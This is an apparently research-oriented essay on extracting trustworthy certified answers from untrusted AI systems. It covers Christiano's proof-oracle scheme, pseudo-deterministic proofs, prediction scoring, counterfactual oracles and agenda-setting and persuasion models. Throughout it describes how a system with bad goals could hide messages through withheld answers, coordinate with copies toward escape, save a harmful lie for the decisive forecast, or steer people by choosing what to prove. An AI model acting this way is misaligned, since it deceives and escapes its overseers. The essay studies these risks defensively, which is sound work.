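Christiano argued that no copy would accept the punishment. He imagined a system that cares above all about people pressing its reward button before its punishment button. The copy that withholds 1010 loses what it cares about most, and nothing the other copies do later can make up for that. Another reader, Vladimir Nesov, asked why people couldn't just request the shortest proof in plain English if they could make the system honest. Christiano replied that people can punish only what they can detect, and they can tell when a copy has supplied no proof but not when its proof isn't the shortest.

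Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the copies could cooperate without contact, because each could infer that the others were in the same situation and predict their behavior. Christiano at first disagreed, but added a note to the essay conceding that he could not prove how such a system would behave. It might, for instance, hold back in case it was only a simulation and people would press the real reward button only if the simulated copy held back.

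Wei Dai sharpened the case for cooperation by pointing to *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. In this thought experiment, one agent wants paperclips, another wants staples, and a digit of pi decides which of them controls the universe. Whoever gets control finds that the universe can produce either 10^10 of what it wants or 10^20 of what the other wants. Before learning the digit, both would have agreed that the winner should hand over control, since that gives each an even chance of 10^20 instead of 10^10. The puzzle is whether the winner should still hand over control once it knows it has won.

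The copies may face a similar choice. In the example with eight questions, five copies fail and are punished even if all of them are honest. A copy that chooses a policy before seeing its question therefore has a five in eight chance of punishment. Joining the plan to deliver 1110 raises that chance to six in eight. But if the hidden message leads to an escape, and the escaped AI reverses or compensates for the punishments, every copy may be better off.

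The reader cousin_it had a related worry that a system which considers many possible worlds outside its box might conspire with other AIs or act just as people are about to shut it off. Christiano then added a second note saying that the scheme doesn't work at all, and referred readers to the remarks by Wei Dai and cousin_it. He had offered it as a way to use a system with terrible goals, but it required people to know which of those goals came first. Some systems might well have the simple, short-sighted goals he described, but anyone who could verify that would already have solved much of the problem that certified outputs are meant to avoid.

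### Making the system prove a "no"

Interactive proofs can fix this without relying on rewards. Checking whether a proof of a given length begins with certain digits takes a limited amount of memory, so by IP = PSPACE an interactive proof can certify either answer. To mislead people into believing that no proof begins with 10, a copy would have to convince the checker of a falsehood, and it would almost certainly fail. If the copy gives no response, the search stops, whereas Christiano's scheme treated no response as a "no" and continued the search.

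Complexity theorists had already studied this kind of guarantee for its own sake. *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden, 2017) considers problems with many correct solutions, where a checker gets help from an untrusted prover with unlimited computing power. With high probability, the checker outputs the canonical solution if the prover is honest, and either that solution or nothing if the prover is dishonest.

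One example is matching two networks. In the first, lines join A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. In the second, lines join 1 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 4 and 4 to 1. There are eight ways to match letters with numbers so that the lines agree, so a producer free to pick any of them would have three bits of choice. The canonical matching is the one that comes first in dictionary order when the numbers are listed from A to D, which pairs A, B, C and D with 1, 3, 2 and 4.

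To certify this, the producer has to show that no valid matching begins with 1, 2:

1. The checker colours A and 1 red, and B and 2 blue. If a valid matching began with 1, 2, the two coloured networks would be identical apart from their labels.
2. The checker secretly picks one of the networks, scrambles its labels and asks the producer which one it was.
3. If the networks really differ, a powerful producer can always tell. Here the red and blue points are joined in one network but not in the other.
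4. If the networks were identical apart from their labels, the producer could only guess. It would be right 20 times in a row less than once in a million.

The checker could detect the difference without help in a network of four points, but the same test works for networks with thousands. Goldwasser and colleagues use a series of such tests to establish the whole canonical matching in a fixed number of rounds.

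They also show that this is unlikely to work for the hardest problems in NP, such as the general rota problem. If a method with a fixed number of rounds worked for these problems, many complexity classes that researchers believe are different would be the same. If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the problem, the method used for the sum over *p* and *q* can certify that a solution comes first in alphabetical order. But the producer must then compute the same enormous sums as before, and a system that can find a proof may be unable to show that it is the canonical one. *Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2019) studies proofs of this kind that also require little computation from the prover.

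### What silence can convey

A system that must prove its answer, whether "yes" or "no", can still give no answer. A *withheld answer* is a valid output that the system could find but does not supply. Suppose people ask whether encryption schemes A, B and C each meet a formal definition of security, and they plan to adopt the first one shown to meet it. The system can prove that all three do, but it has also found a flaw in C that the definition doesn't cover. It supplies only the proof for C, so people adopt the flawed scheme even though the certificate they received is valid.

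Each question that the system may decline gives it at most one bit of choice. Eighty questions allow up to 80 bits, or about 1.2 septillion patterns of answers and silences, which is enough to spell out any sequence of 17 letters. If the system can't settle 30 of the questions, the maximum falls to 50 bits, because it can choose only whether to answer the other 50.

Christiano's faster scheme can leak much more than 80 bits, because its last message is a whole proof. The system could report failure on every question that includes a random condition, so that people would wrongly conclude that only one proof existed. It could then send any valid proof of the agreed length. A program inside the filter might expose this lie by renaming a variable in the proof to produce a second valid one, but lies about only some of the conditions would be harder to catch.

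One remedy is to ask several different systems. A single answer is enough, so withholding it works only if every system that could answer stays silent. People can also stop using a system they suspect, or try to modify it. Asking several systems works best when they are about equally capable. If only the strongest can solve the problem, the others have no answer to give, and their silence doesn't show whether the strongest is withholding one. Similar systems might also withhold the same answers without communicating, as Yudkowsky feared the copies would.

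People can also include test questions of known difficulty. Suppose 10 of the 80 questions are tests that the system ought to pass and can't distinguish from the rest. If it withholds five answers at random, it has a 50% chance of avoiding all the tests. If it withholds only one, which may be all it needs, the chance is 87.5%. Failing a test also doesn't prove bad intent, because nobody can reliably predict which problems a new kind of system will find hard, and problems with known solutions may not be a good guide to unsolved ones.

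A third remedy is to decide all the questions in advance, including what to ask after each answer or silence. The system then can't lead people to a question they never meant to ask, though it can still choose among the planned branches. With 5 questions there are at most 32 outcomes, which people could review in full, but with 80 questions there would be too many to review.

A stricter plan is to ask the same list of questions whatever the answers are. *Witness Finding in the Black-Box Setting* shows that recovering a solution of *n* digits this way takes on the order of *n*² yes-or-no questions, while a search that adapts to each answer needs about *n*. For 1,000 digits, that is roughly a million questions instead of a thousand. Even with a fixed list, the lack of an answer can influence what people do afterwards, unless they also decide beforehand what they will do in that case. People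 who can plan a whole research programme that way may not need much help from the AI.

Timing is easier to control. People can set a deadline, always report the result at that moment, and treat a late answer as no answer. This causes delays, because an easy question takes as long as a hard one. With a deadline of three hours, the average that OpenAI's models spent on each of their October results, 80 questions in a row would take ten days, and any problem that needed four hours would look like a failure. The filter also has to hide everything else that varies with the system's work, such as its power consumption or a crash halfway through.

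### The price of a canonical answer

People can sometimes easily ensure that a question has only one correct answer by wording it more precisely. For example, 30 can be factored in several ways, but if people ask for its prime factors in ascending order, the only correct answer is 2, 3, 5. A program can quickly check that these numbers are prime.

In *Probabilistic Search Algorithms with Unique Answers and Their Cryptographic Applications* (2011), Gat and Goldwasser study programs that search randomly but almost always return the same answer. Researchers now call such programs *pseudodeterministic*. For example, there are ten numbers between 1 and 22 whose powers, when divided by 23, leave every remainder from 1 to 22. A random search could return any of the ten, but a search for the smallest always returns 5. For certain large primes, Gat and Goldwasser give a fast method that almost always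 returns the same number of this kind.

One proposed use is generating public constants for cryptography. If a simple rule had fixed the constant *Q* in NIST's random-number generator, the generator's author could not have derived it from a secret number. The rule's author would still have had some choice, but far less.

These programs run on the user's own computer, so they involve no untrusted prover. They don't exist for every problem that ordinary random search can solve. Goldreich (2025), in *Multi-pseudodeterministic algorithms*, relaxes the requirement to a limited number of canonical answers and shows that this makes more problems efficiently solvable. If an untrusted producer could pick among four such answers, it would have two bits of choice. That may be tolerable for a proof, but it is less so for a program that controls something important.

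Requiring the shortest proof is demanding for real theorems. Christiano guessed that a hundred smart people might prove the Riemann hypothesis in a hundred years, but he very much doubted that they could find its shortest proof or show that they had. A computer could in principle try every shorter string, but for a proof of 1,000 binary digits there are about 2^1,000 of them. Random conditions have a similar problem. A system can easily satisfy a few by renaming variables or reordering lemmas, but the last remaining proof that satisfies all of them may be far harder to find than the first proof was. That proof may also be very hard to read.

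An easier but weaker option is to standardise the proof after the producer has supplied it. A trusted program could rename the variables in order of appearance, delete unused lemmas and sort the rest by a fixed rule. This would remove the producer's choice of names and lemma order. The checker can then recheck the rewritten proof, so a bug in the rewriting program can't make a false theorem pass. The producer could still choose between different arguments for the same theorem, though, and a long proof contains many such choices.

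Programs cause more trouble because people run them. No general method can find the shortest program that meets a specification, since that would require deciding how every shorter program behaves. But a computer could in principle find the shortest program that has a correctness proof of at most a million lines. That program would have no room for hidden extras, but it would also leave out any precaution that the specification didn't require, such as the size check missing from lean-zip's archive reader.

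Removing the producer's choice also doesn't make an ordinary answer safe. Christiano gives the example of a world in which almost all cures for cancer would also wipe out humanity. A valid cure picked at random would then be nearly as deadly as one picked by a hostile system.

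## Using predictions that can be tested

People can check a prediction only after the event, unlike a proof, which they can check before relying on it. If an AI system forecasts on Monday that a river will flood on Thursday, residents have to decide whether to move their furniture upstairs before anyone can confirm that the forecast is right.

Until then, they have to rely on the system's record on earlier predictions. A record is a much weaker certificate than a proof, because past successes are evidence about the next case only if it resembles them, whereas a valid proof establishes its theorem completely.

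### What 300 correct predictions establish

Suppose an electricity company asks a system each morning whether demand will exceed the grid's safe limit, and the system is right 300 days in a row. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of such a run would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, and a higher error rate would make it smaller. The company can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%.

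In general, *n* tests without an error give an upper limit of about 3/*n*. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that have not appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no cases does not show a treatment is harmless, and advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked. The electricity company would need three million correct forecasts to lower the limit to one in a million, and collecting them would take more than 8,000 years.

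The calculation assumes that future days come from the same mix as the tested ones. If all 300 days were mild, they provide little evidence about a heatwave. Testing in every season reduces this problem, but it doesn't help against a system with bad goals. Such a system could be wrong only on the day when an error would black out the city, and it would pass the test unless that day was among the 300. Over ten years it would make one error in about 3,650 forecasts, so the company's conclusion about the error rate would still be correct.

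When Freivalds's method checks a matrix product, the producer must commit to the whole answer before the checker chooses what to test. A forecaster, by contrast, commits to one case at a time and may recognise the case that matters. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) goes further, arguing that if people know only that developers trained a model to predict, nothing they do with it is safe, because it could behave in any way on unfamiliar inputs.

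The record also has to include failures. If 1,024 systems guess at random on ten yes-or-no questions, on average one of them gets all ten right. A producer that can submit many forecasters, or make many forecasts and publish only the successful ones, can create an impressive record without any skill.

Forecasts can have specification gaps too, because someone has to define what counts as a correct forecast. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a model that predicts what a security camera in a vault will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the forecast "the camera will show a diamond" is still correct.

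### Scoring probabilities

Many useful forecasts are probabilities. A single event can't refute a forecast of 70%, so people score many forecasts and average the scores. The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

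Suppose the system believes the probability is 70%. If it reports 70%, it expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it reports 90%, it expects 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. In general, reporting *p* gives an expected score of 0.21 + (*p* − 0.7)², which is lowest, and therefore best, when the system reports 70%. A scoring rule is called *strictly proper* if only the honest report gets the best expected score, whatever the forecaster believes.

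Some sensible-looking scoring rules don't reward honest reports. If the penalty were the plain difference between forecast and outcome, without squaring, a forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for reporting 70%, but only 0.3 for reporting 100%. Forecasters scored this way would learn to claim certainty.

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting the probabilities it believes. A system with other goals may accept a worse score. Reporting 90% when it believes 70% worsens its expected Brier score by 0.04 on that question, and nobody can detect the lie from one outcome.

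### How well AI systems forecast

By late 2026, the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people on questions in public competitions. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20.03 points. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer ranking, and a team of all 274 AI systems lost by 12.08 points.

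ForecastBench, another comparison, uses only questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so a system can't have seen the answers in training. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. An earlier report from the institute, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had put the superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points and projected parity for November.

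Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the July result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake, but its objections are specific. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the forecasters worked largely alone, although teams do better. The institute acknowledges that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time. The objection about the forecasts' age does not apply to Metaculus, where people still compete every season.

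Another objection is that AI systems may copy prediction markets, where people bet on events. ForecastBench shows the systems the current market price on many of its questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the forecasters with enough settled market questions to test. It found that 442 of them had done worse than the price they were given and none had clearly beaten it. The superforecasters hadn't clearly beaten it either, so this is no evidence that people are better. But a good score on such questions may show little about how well a system would forecast where no market exists, which is where people would need it most.

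### Two laboratory tests

Scientists can often test a prediction themselves instead of waiting for events. In 2020 Jonathan Stokes, James Collins and their colleagues at MIT trained a neural network on 2,335 molecules whose effect on *E. coli* they had measured. The network then ranked about 6,000 other compounds, most developed as drugs, by how likely they were to stop the bacteria from growing. The team tested 99 of the highest-ranked compounds and 51 worked, compared with 2 of the 63 low-ranked compounds they tested. One of the successes, halicin, also cleared infections in mice.

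This kind of test is close to ideal for checking an untrusted AI's predictions, because it is cheap and whether bacteria grow in a dish does not depend on the network's motives. The team also tested low-ranked compounds, which showed that the ranking was informative. But the test measures only growth in a dish, so an AI that wanted to harm patients could give a high rank to a compound that kills bacteria and slowly damages the liver.

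The other case concerns new materials. In November 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported that in 17 days it had made 41 of 58 compounds that computer calculations had predicted would be stable. In 2024 the chemists Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and their colleagues argued that none of the materials was new. By their analysis, about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which atoms of different metals share the same positions at random, rather than being arranged in a regular order as predicted.

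The dispute was largely about the software that checked the results. The A-Lab used it to identify each product from how the product scattered X-rays, but the ordered and disordered versions can produce very similar patterns. A laboratory test depends on the accuracy of its measurement, and any AI that interprets the measurement becomes part of the trusted base.

### The forecast and the program behind it

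It matters whether people accept a forecast or a forecasting program. A forecast is just a number. A producer that gives 300 forecasts in whole percentages can use them to send at most about 2,000 bits, and rounding the forecasts to the nearest 10% roughly halves that limit.

People can freeze a forecasting program and test it on thousands of past cases, and it can't change its behaviour when its author learns something new. But running it raises the same questions as running any code from an untrusted author, including what else the program does. A proof that it stays within its own memory wouldn't show that its predictions are accurate, and accuracy can't be proved in advance because no one can write next year's electricity demand into a specification. The program might also contain a rule that applies only on one future date, which tests on past cases would not reveal.

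### Forecasts that change the outcome

In the cases so far, the forecast has not affected the event it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies forecasts that do. Suppose a bank's model estimates that a customer is likely to default on a loan. Because of this estimate, the bank charges a higher interest rate to cover the risk, and the higher payments make default more likely.

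*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives the example of a hypothetical company whose profit is 70% of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60% of the profit the system predicts. If the company would have made 6, a published forecast of 6 raises the profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. If people retrain the system on that result and it predicts 7.8, the profit becomes 8.88. Further rounds approach 10.5, where the forecast is correct because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way if the forecast's influence is weak enough and the scoring rule meets certain conditions.

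An accurate forecast of this kind can do harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital starts limiting the therapy to patients who are predicted to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours lose the therapy because their prospects are worse, even though their tumours respond to it best. Suppose that, with treatment, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survived six months, and that without treatment survival in the fast-growing group falls to 20%. The model now separates the two groups better than before, so anyone monitoring that separation will see an improvement.

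Other forecasts cause outcomes that make them wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) imagines a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%. Every forecast is then wrong, because a forecast above 50% leads to distancing, which always prevents the cases, and without distancing they always occur. The system can instead forecast what will happen with distancing and without it, and both forecasts can be correct.

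However, forecasts for several options let the system influence which one people choose. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives an example from earlier work in which plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B has 25%. If the system reports this honestly, people choose A, and its expected Brier score is 0.25, where lower is better. If it claims that A has only a 20% chance, people choose B, and its expected score is 0.1875, because B's outcome is easier to predict. People don't discover the lie because they never try A.

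Hudson's remedy is to have two systems compete and to score each relative to the other. A more predictable plan then gives neither an advantage. The proof assumes that both systems know the true probabilities and care only about their scores. Two systems that both wanted plan A to fail could tell the same lie without lowering either one's score.

### When a dishonest forecast scores best

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, ask whether a better scoring rule could solve the problem. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once people have seen it. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability *p* that depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Readers react, and the actual probability becomes

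*p* − 1.5 × (*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

Three forecasts are honest: 10%, 60% and 90%. The Brier score favours none of them.

| Published forecast | Actual probability of a bank run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A system optimised only for its score would announce that a bank run was certain, and the announcement would very probably cause one. If the system announces probability *p* and the actual probability is *q*, its expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², where lower is better. The second term penalises dishonesty, but the first is smallest when the outcome is nearly certain, so a system that takes account of its own influence can gain by making events more predictable, even without malice.

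Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which exactly one honest forecast exists and another forecast scores better. They also prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, except possibly where it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

For questions with two outcomes, if the forecast's effect on the event has a known limit, some scoring rules can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as people like. But these rules weight accuracy very unevenly across probabilities. Suppose a change in the forecast can shift the actual probability by up to the same amount, and people want the best-scoring forecast to be within one percentage point of that probability. The rule that Oesterheld and colleagues construct then makes accuracy near 67% about 4,000 times as important as accuracy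 near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero.

They also suggest changing the training instead of the rule. Each training step treats the outcome as fixed and rewards the forecast only for matching it better, as in the retraining example with the company's profit. This leads to honest forecasts under suitable conditions, but the final forecast may depend on the initial one. In the bank example, it could be 10% or 90%. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, adds that a forecaster that influences events can pass every test of whether its probabilities match what happens and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

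### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is the *counterfactual oracle*, which forecasts what would happen if nobody saw its answer. It works as follows when each answer has a 1% chance of being hidden.

1. People ask a precisely defined question, such as what a company's profit will be next quarter.
2. The system gives its answer, and a random draw that it can't predict decides what happens next.
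3. In 99 cases out of 100, the operators shut the system down with a reward of zero and then read the answer.
4. In the remaining case, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated program waits for the real result, scores the answer with a proper scoring rule and gives the system its reward.

The system can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so its best policy is to report honestly what it expects to happen if the answer stays hidden. For the company in the earlier example, it would forecast a profit of 6, although the profit would be 7.8 if people read the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way on 26 fictional companies. The network's error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones.

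Only one question in 100 is scored, and people don't get to read the answer to that question. To collect 300 scored answers, they would need to ask about 30,000 questions. They also must not ask a second system the same question after hiding the first system's answer, because the first system might then forecast a world in which people read the second system's answer. They can ask only questions that the automated program can settle. If they ask whether a treatment works, somebody has to try the treatment even when the answer stays hidden.

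Counterfactual oracles are well suited to warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future dangers want self-defeating forecasts. An oracle can forecast a surge in Covid-19 cases, and the government can then prevent it. The published forecast will look wrong afterwards, so people should judge the system by its hidden answers. The paper also proposes a version that hides answers only in the world model the system uses for planning, so no real answers have to be hidden.

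Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the system may be arbitrarily intelligent and would manipulate its readers if that increased its reward. Their design removes the reward for manipulation, but it relies on the system caring only about the reward for the current question and being unable to tamper with the scoring program or the random draw. A system that wants something to happen in the world after its shutdown has a 99% chance that people will read its answer, and if it lies, it risks only a reward that it may not value. If it saves its one harmful lie for the question that matters, there is a 1% chance that the scoring program will examine that answer.

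## Choosing the questions and explaining the answers

An AI system that supplies only true, certified results can still steer the people who rely on them if it helps choose the questions, decides which results to show, or explains what the results mean. Economists and political scientists have long studied how much power such choices give to people who never lie, and much of what they found applies to AI.

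### The order of the votes

Suppose a committee of three has to adopt one of three encryption designs, each with a valid proof of security.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | A | B | C |
| Member 2 | B | C | A |
| Member 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three members prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The committee votes on two designs and then puts the winner against the third:

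- If it starts with A against B, A wins and then loses to C.
- If it starts with B against C, B wins and then loses to A.
- If it starts with A against C, C wins and then loses to B.

The design left out of the first vote always wins. An AI system that drafts the agenda can therefore choose which design becomes the standard, even though every proof is valid and every count is correct.

Members who look ahead can change the result. If the first vote is A against B, member 1 can see that A would then lose to C. Member 1 prefers B to C, so it makes sense to vote for B, which then wins. The agenda still decides the outcome, but each order of votes now leads to a different winner than before.

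When options differ along two or more dimensions, such as cost and speed, usually no option beats all the others in a majority vote. Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that, if voters don't look ahead, whoever sets the agenda can use a series of majority votes to get from almost any option to any other, including one that every voter likes less than the starting point.

A single reader with consistent preferences can't be led in circles like this, but may have only one proposal to consider. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal modelled that situation in 1978. Suppose the deciding voter wants a town to spend £10 million on schools, and the budget stays at £4 million if voters reject the official proposal. The voter will accept any increase that keeps the budget below £16 million, because the result is closer to £10 million than £4 million is. An official who wants to spend as much as possible can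 therefore get almost £16 million. If rejection left the schools with nothing, the official could get almost £20 million. An AI system that shows people one certified design has similar power over them if they have no workable alternative.

### Evidence that the sender can leave out

A sound checker stops a producer from forging evidence but not from withholding it. In 1981 the economist Paul Milgrom analysed a seller in this position and found that a wary buyer can infer a lot from the seller's silence. Suppose a program's security is scored from 1 to 10, with every score equally likely. The AI system that wrote the program knows the score and can either prove it or stay silent, and its goal is to make people believe the score is high.

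1. If people took silence to mean an average score, 5.5, the system would prove any score of 6 or more and hide the rest.
2. People who realise this lower their estimate for a silent system to 3, the average of 1 to 5. The system now gains by proving a 4 or a 5.
3. Silence then means 3 at most, and 2 on average, so the system gains by proving a 3.
4. The estimate falls to 1.5, and the system proves a 2. Silence now means a score of 1.

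Ronald Dye showed in 1985 why this reasoning fails when the sender may have had nothing to show. Suppose the system fails to find a proof half the time, whatever the score. Out of 100 programs, 50 then have no proof, and their average score is 5.5. If the system also withholds the proofs it finds for scores from 1 to 4, another 20 programs come without a proof, with an average score of 2.5. The average of all 70 is about 4.6. Proving a 4 would lower people's estimate and proving a 5 would raise it, so the system has reason to prove only scores of 5 or more. Even a wary audience will therefore estimate a program with a score of 1 at about 4.6 if it comes without a proof.

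Dye's model fits a theorem-proving AI better than Milgrom's does, because such an AI often genuinely fails to find a proof, and nobody knows how often it could have succeeded. Milgrom's reasoning works when people know the evidence exists, as they do with the results of tests the AI certainly ran.

Both models also assume that people know what the sender wants them to believe. A system that wanted people to reject a sound program would hide the program's high scores, and people who assumed the worst about missing scores would reject it. So people still need some knowledge of the system's motives to interpret what it withholds.

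### A truthful test that misleads

Requiring the sender to report every result doesn't solve the problem if the sender chooses the test. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) describes a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate and must report the result truthfully, and the judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

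The judge convicts nobody without an investigation and 30 defendants with a perfect one. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of those 60 defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts all 60.

The judge gains nothing from this investigation. Acquitting everyone would have been right in 70 cases out of 100. The judge now convicts 30 guilty defendants and acquits 40 innocent ones, so the judge is still right in 70.

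An AI system that chooses what to prove can do the same. Suppose 30 of 100 encryption designs are secure, and people adopt any design that is at least 50% likely to be secure. The system suggests certifying a property that all 30 secure designs and 30 of the insecure ones have. People adopt the 60 certified designs, half of which are insecure, even though every certificate is valid.

The model fits if people settle on the property before anyone tests the designs and then see every result. But the prosecutor doesn't know who is guilty when choosing the investigation, whereas a capable AI may already know which designs are flawed and choose the property accordingly. The prosecutor also has to know the judge's initial beliefs. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who doesn't, which better describes an AI that has just met its readers. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, the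 sender can sometimes replace the official report with its own message, which a sound checker would prevent.

Finally, the judge in the model reasons perfectly about probabilities, but a busy engineer who sees the word "certified" might adopt a design without asking how many insecure designs also have the certified property.

### When the system proposes the theorems

The sceptic in the argument for the provability oracle accepted proofs of theorems that people had chosen, but not theorems that the AI suggested. A system that answers 20 yes-or-no questions has at most 20 bits of choice. A system that picks 20 theorems from a list of 1,000 has about 138 bits, and one that writes its own theorems isn't limited by a list.

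The theorem's content matters more than the number of bits. Suppose the system proposes a design for a new AI and proves that no other design has a higher expected payoff, where each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. Even if the theorem is true, a stranger may still be able to exploit the new AI. Suppose the stranger promises it £1,000 trillion in return for £100, and it gives the promise a one-in-a-trillion chance of being honest. The expected return is £1,000, so the new AI pays. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*. A system that understood this problem could propose the design, let people build it, and later make the offer itself.

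This danger arises when people build something because of a theorem that the system proposed. If people chose the theorem themselves and the system suggests lemmas that might help to prove it, a badly chosen lemma only wastes time.

People could avoid this danger by thinking up all the theorems on their own, but that requires them to understand the subject. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that nobody can work out what they need to know while they lack crucial understanding, so answers can't be cleanly separated from explanations. If he is right, people who collect certified answers without understanding them will get worse at choosing the next question and be more tempted to let the AI choose it.

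### Summaries and selected facts

Experiments suggest that readers' judgments depend heavily on which facts they see and how those facts are presented. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), Alessa and colleagues had 70 people read either customers' product reviews or language-model summaries of such reviews. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read reviews. The study was small and the stakes were low, but nobody had told the models to sell anything.

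For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues ran much larger experiments in which 76,977 people discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it up to 27% more persuasive than giving it a basic instruction. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so the experiments don't show how persuasive the models would have been if they had made only true claims.

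A study without AI provides better evidence about true facts. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) estimated how Facebook posts had affected Americans' willingness to have a Covid-19 vaccine by combining experiments on the effect of individual posts with data on how many people saw each one. Posts that raised doubts about vaccines but had not been flagged as false by fact-checkers had 46 times the total effect of flagged misinformation, mostly because far more people saw them. One widely read story truthfully reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after vaccination. A fact-checker would have passed that story, just as a proof checker passes a true but unrepresentative theorem.

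### The October 2026 release and mathematicians' attention

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers on 6 October shows how certified results can compete for attention. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers cover 372 problems and that 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate four days after the release.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object that AI can now produce proofs with almost no effort, while people have no more time to read them than before. They accuse OpenAI of expecting mathematicians to abandon their own research agendas and become its unpaid moderators. They also doubt that the results are worth the time. To them, a verified proof that nobody can read conveys only one bit, whether or not it was verified. The provability oracle is meant to convey only that bit, which makes it safe but also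 makes its answers of little use to a mathematician who wants new ideas.

In 1979 DeMillo, Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people accept a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing it. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) agrees that acceptance is social but holds that the three misjudged where the process would lead. By 2026 mathematicians trusted the kernel to check proofs and were instead discussing whether the formal statement was the right one.

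Benjamin Friedman, writing for Proofs and Prompts, objects as a sceptic. He believes claims that Lean has verified, but he regards this as an appeal to authority and won't say he knows a result until he has studied it and convinced himself. He borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis, the claim that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Anyone who tries to picture a third point soon sees why there can't be one. Lean checks each step as a sceptic would, but the reader doesn't gain that insight.

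People don't need to meet this standard to use a theorem, since engineers rely every day on results they have never proved, but it matters more when they have to interpret one. The release included OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying the paper was so badly written that it was impossible to read without AI help. To understand part of the proof, she relied on Astra, one of OpenAI's own models, to state two of the main claims, which it pieced together from all over the paper.

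Aaronson nevertheless welcomes the results. The Association for Human Mathematics had complained that mathematicians did not ask for this work. He replies that open problems are there for anyone to solve, even a hated corporation, and that leaving them alone would serve some mathematicians' careers rather than the public. He expects people who understand the new ideas to find many uses for them.

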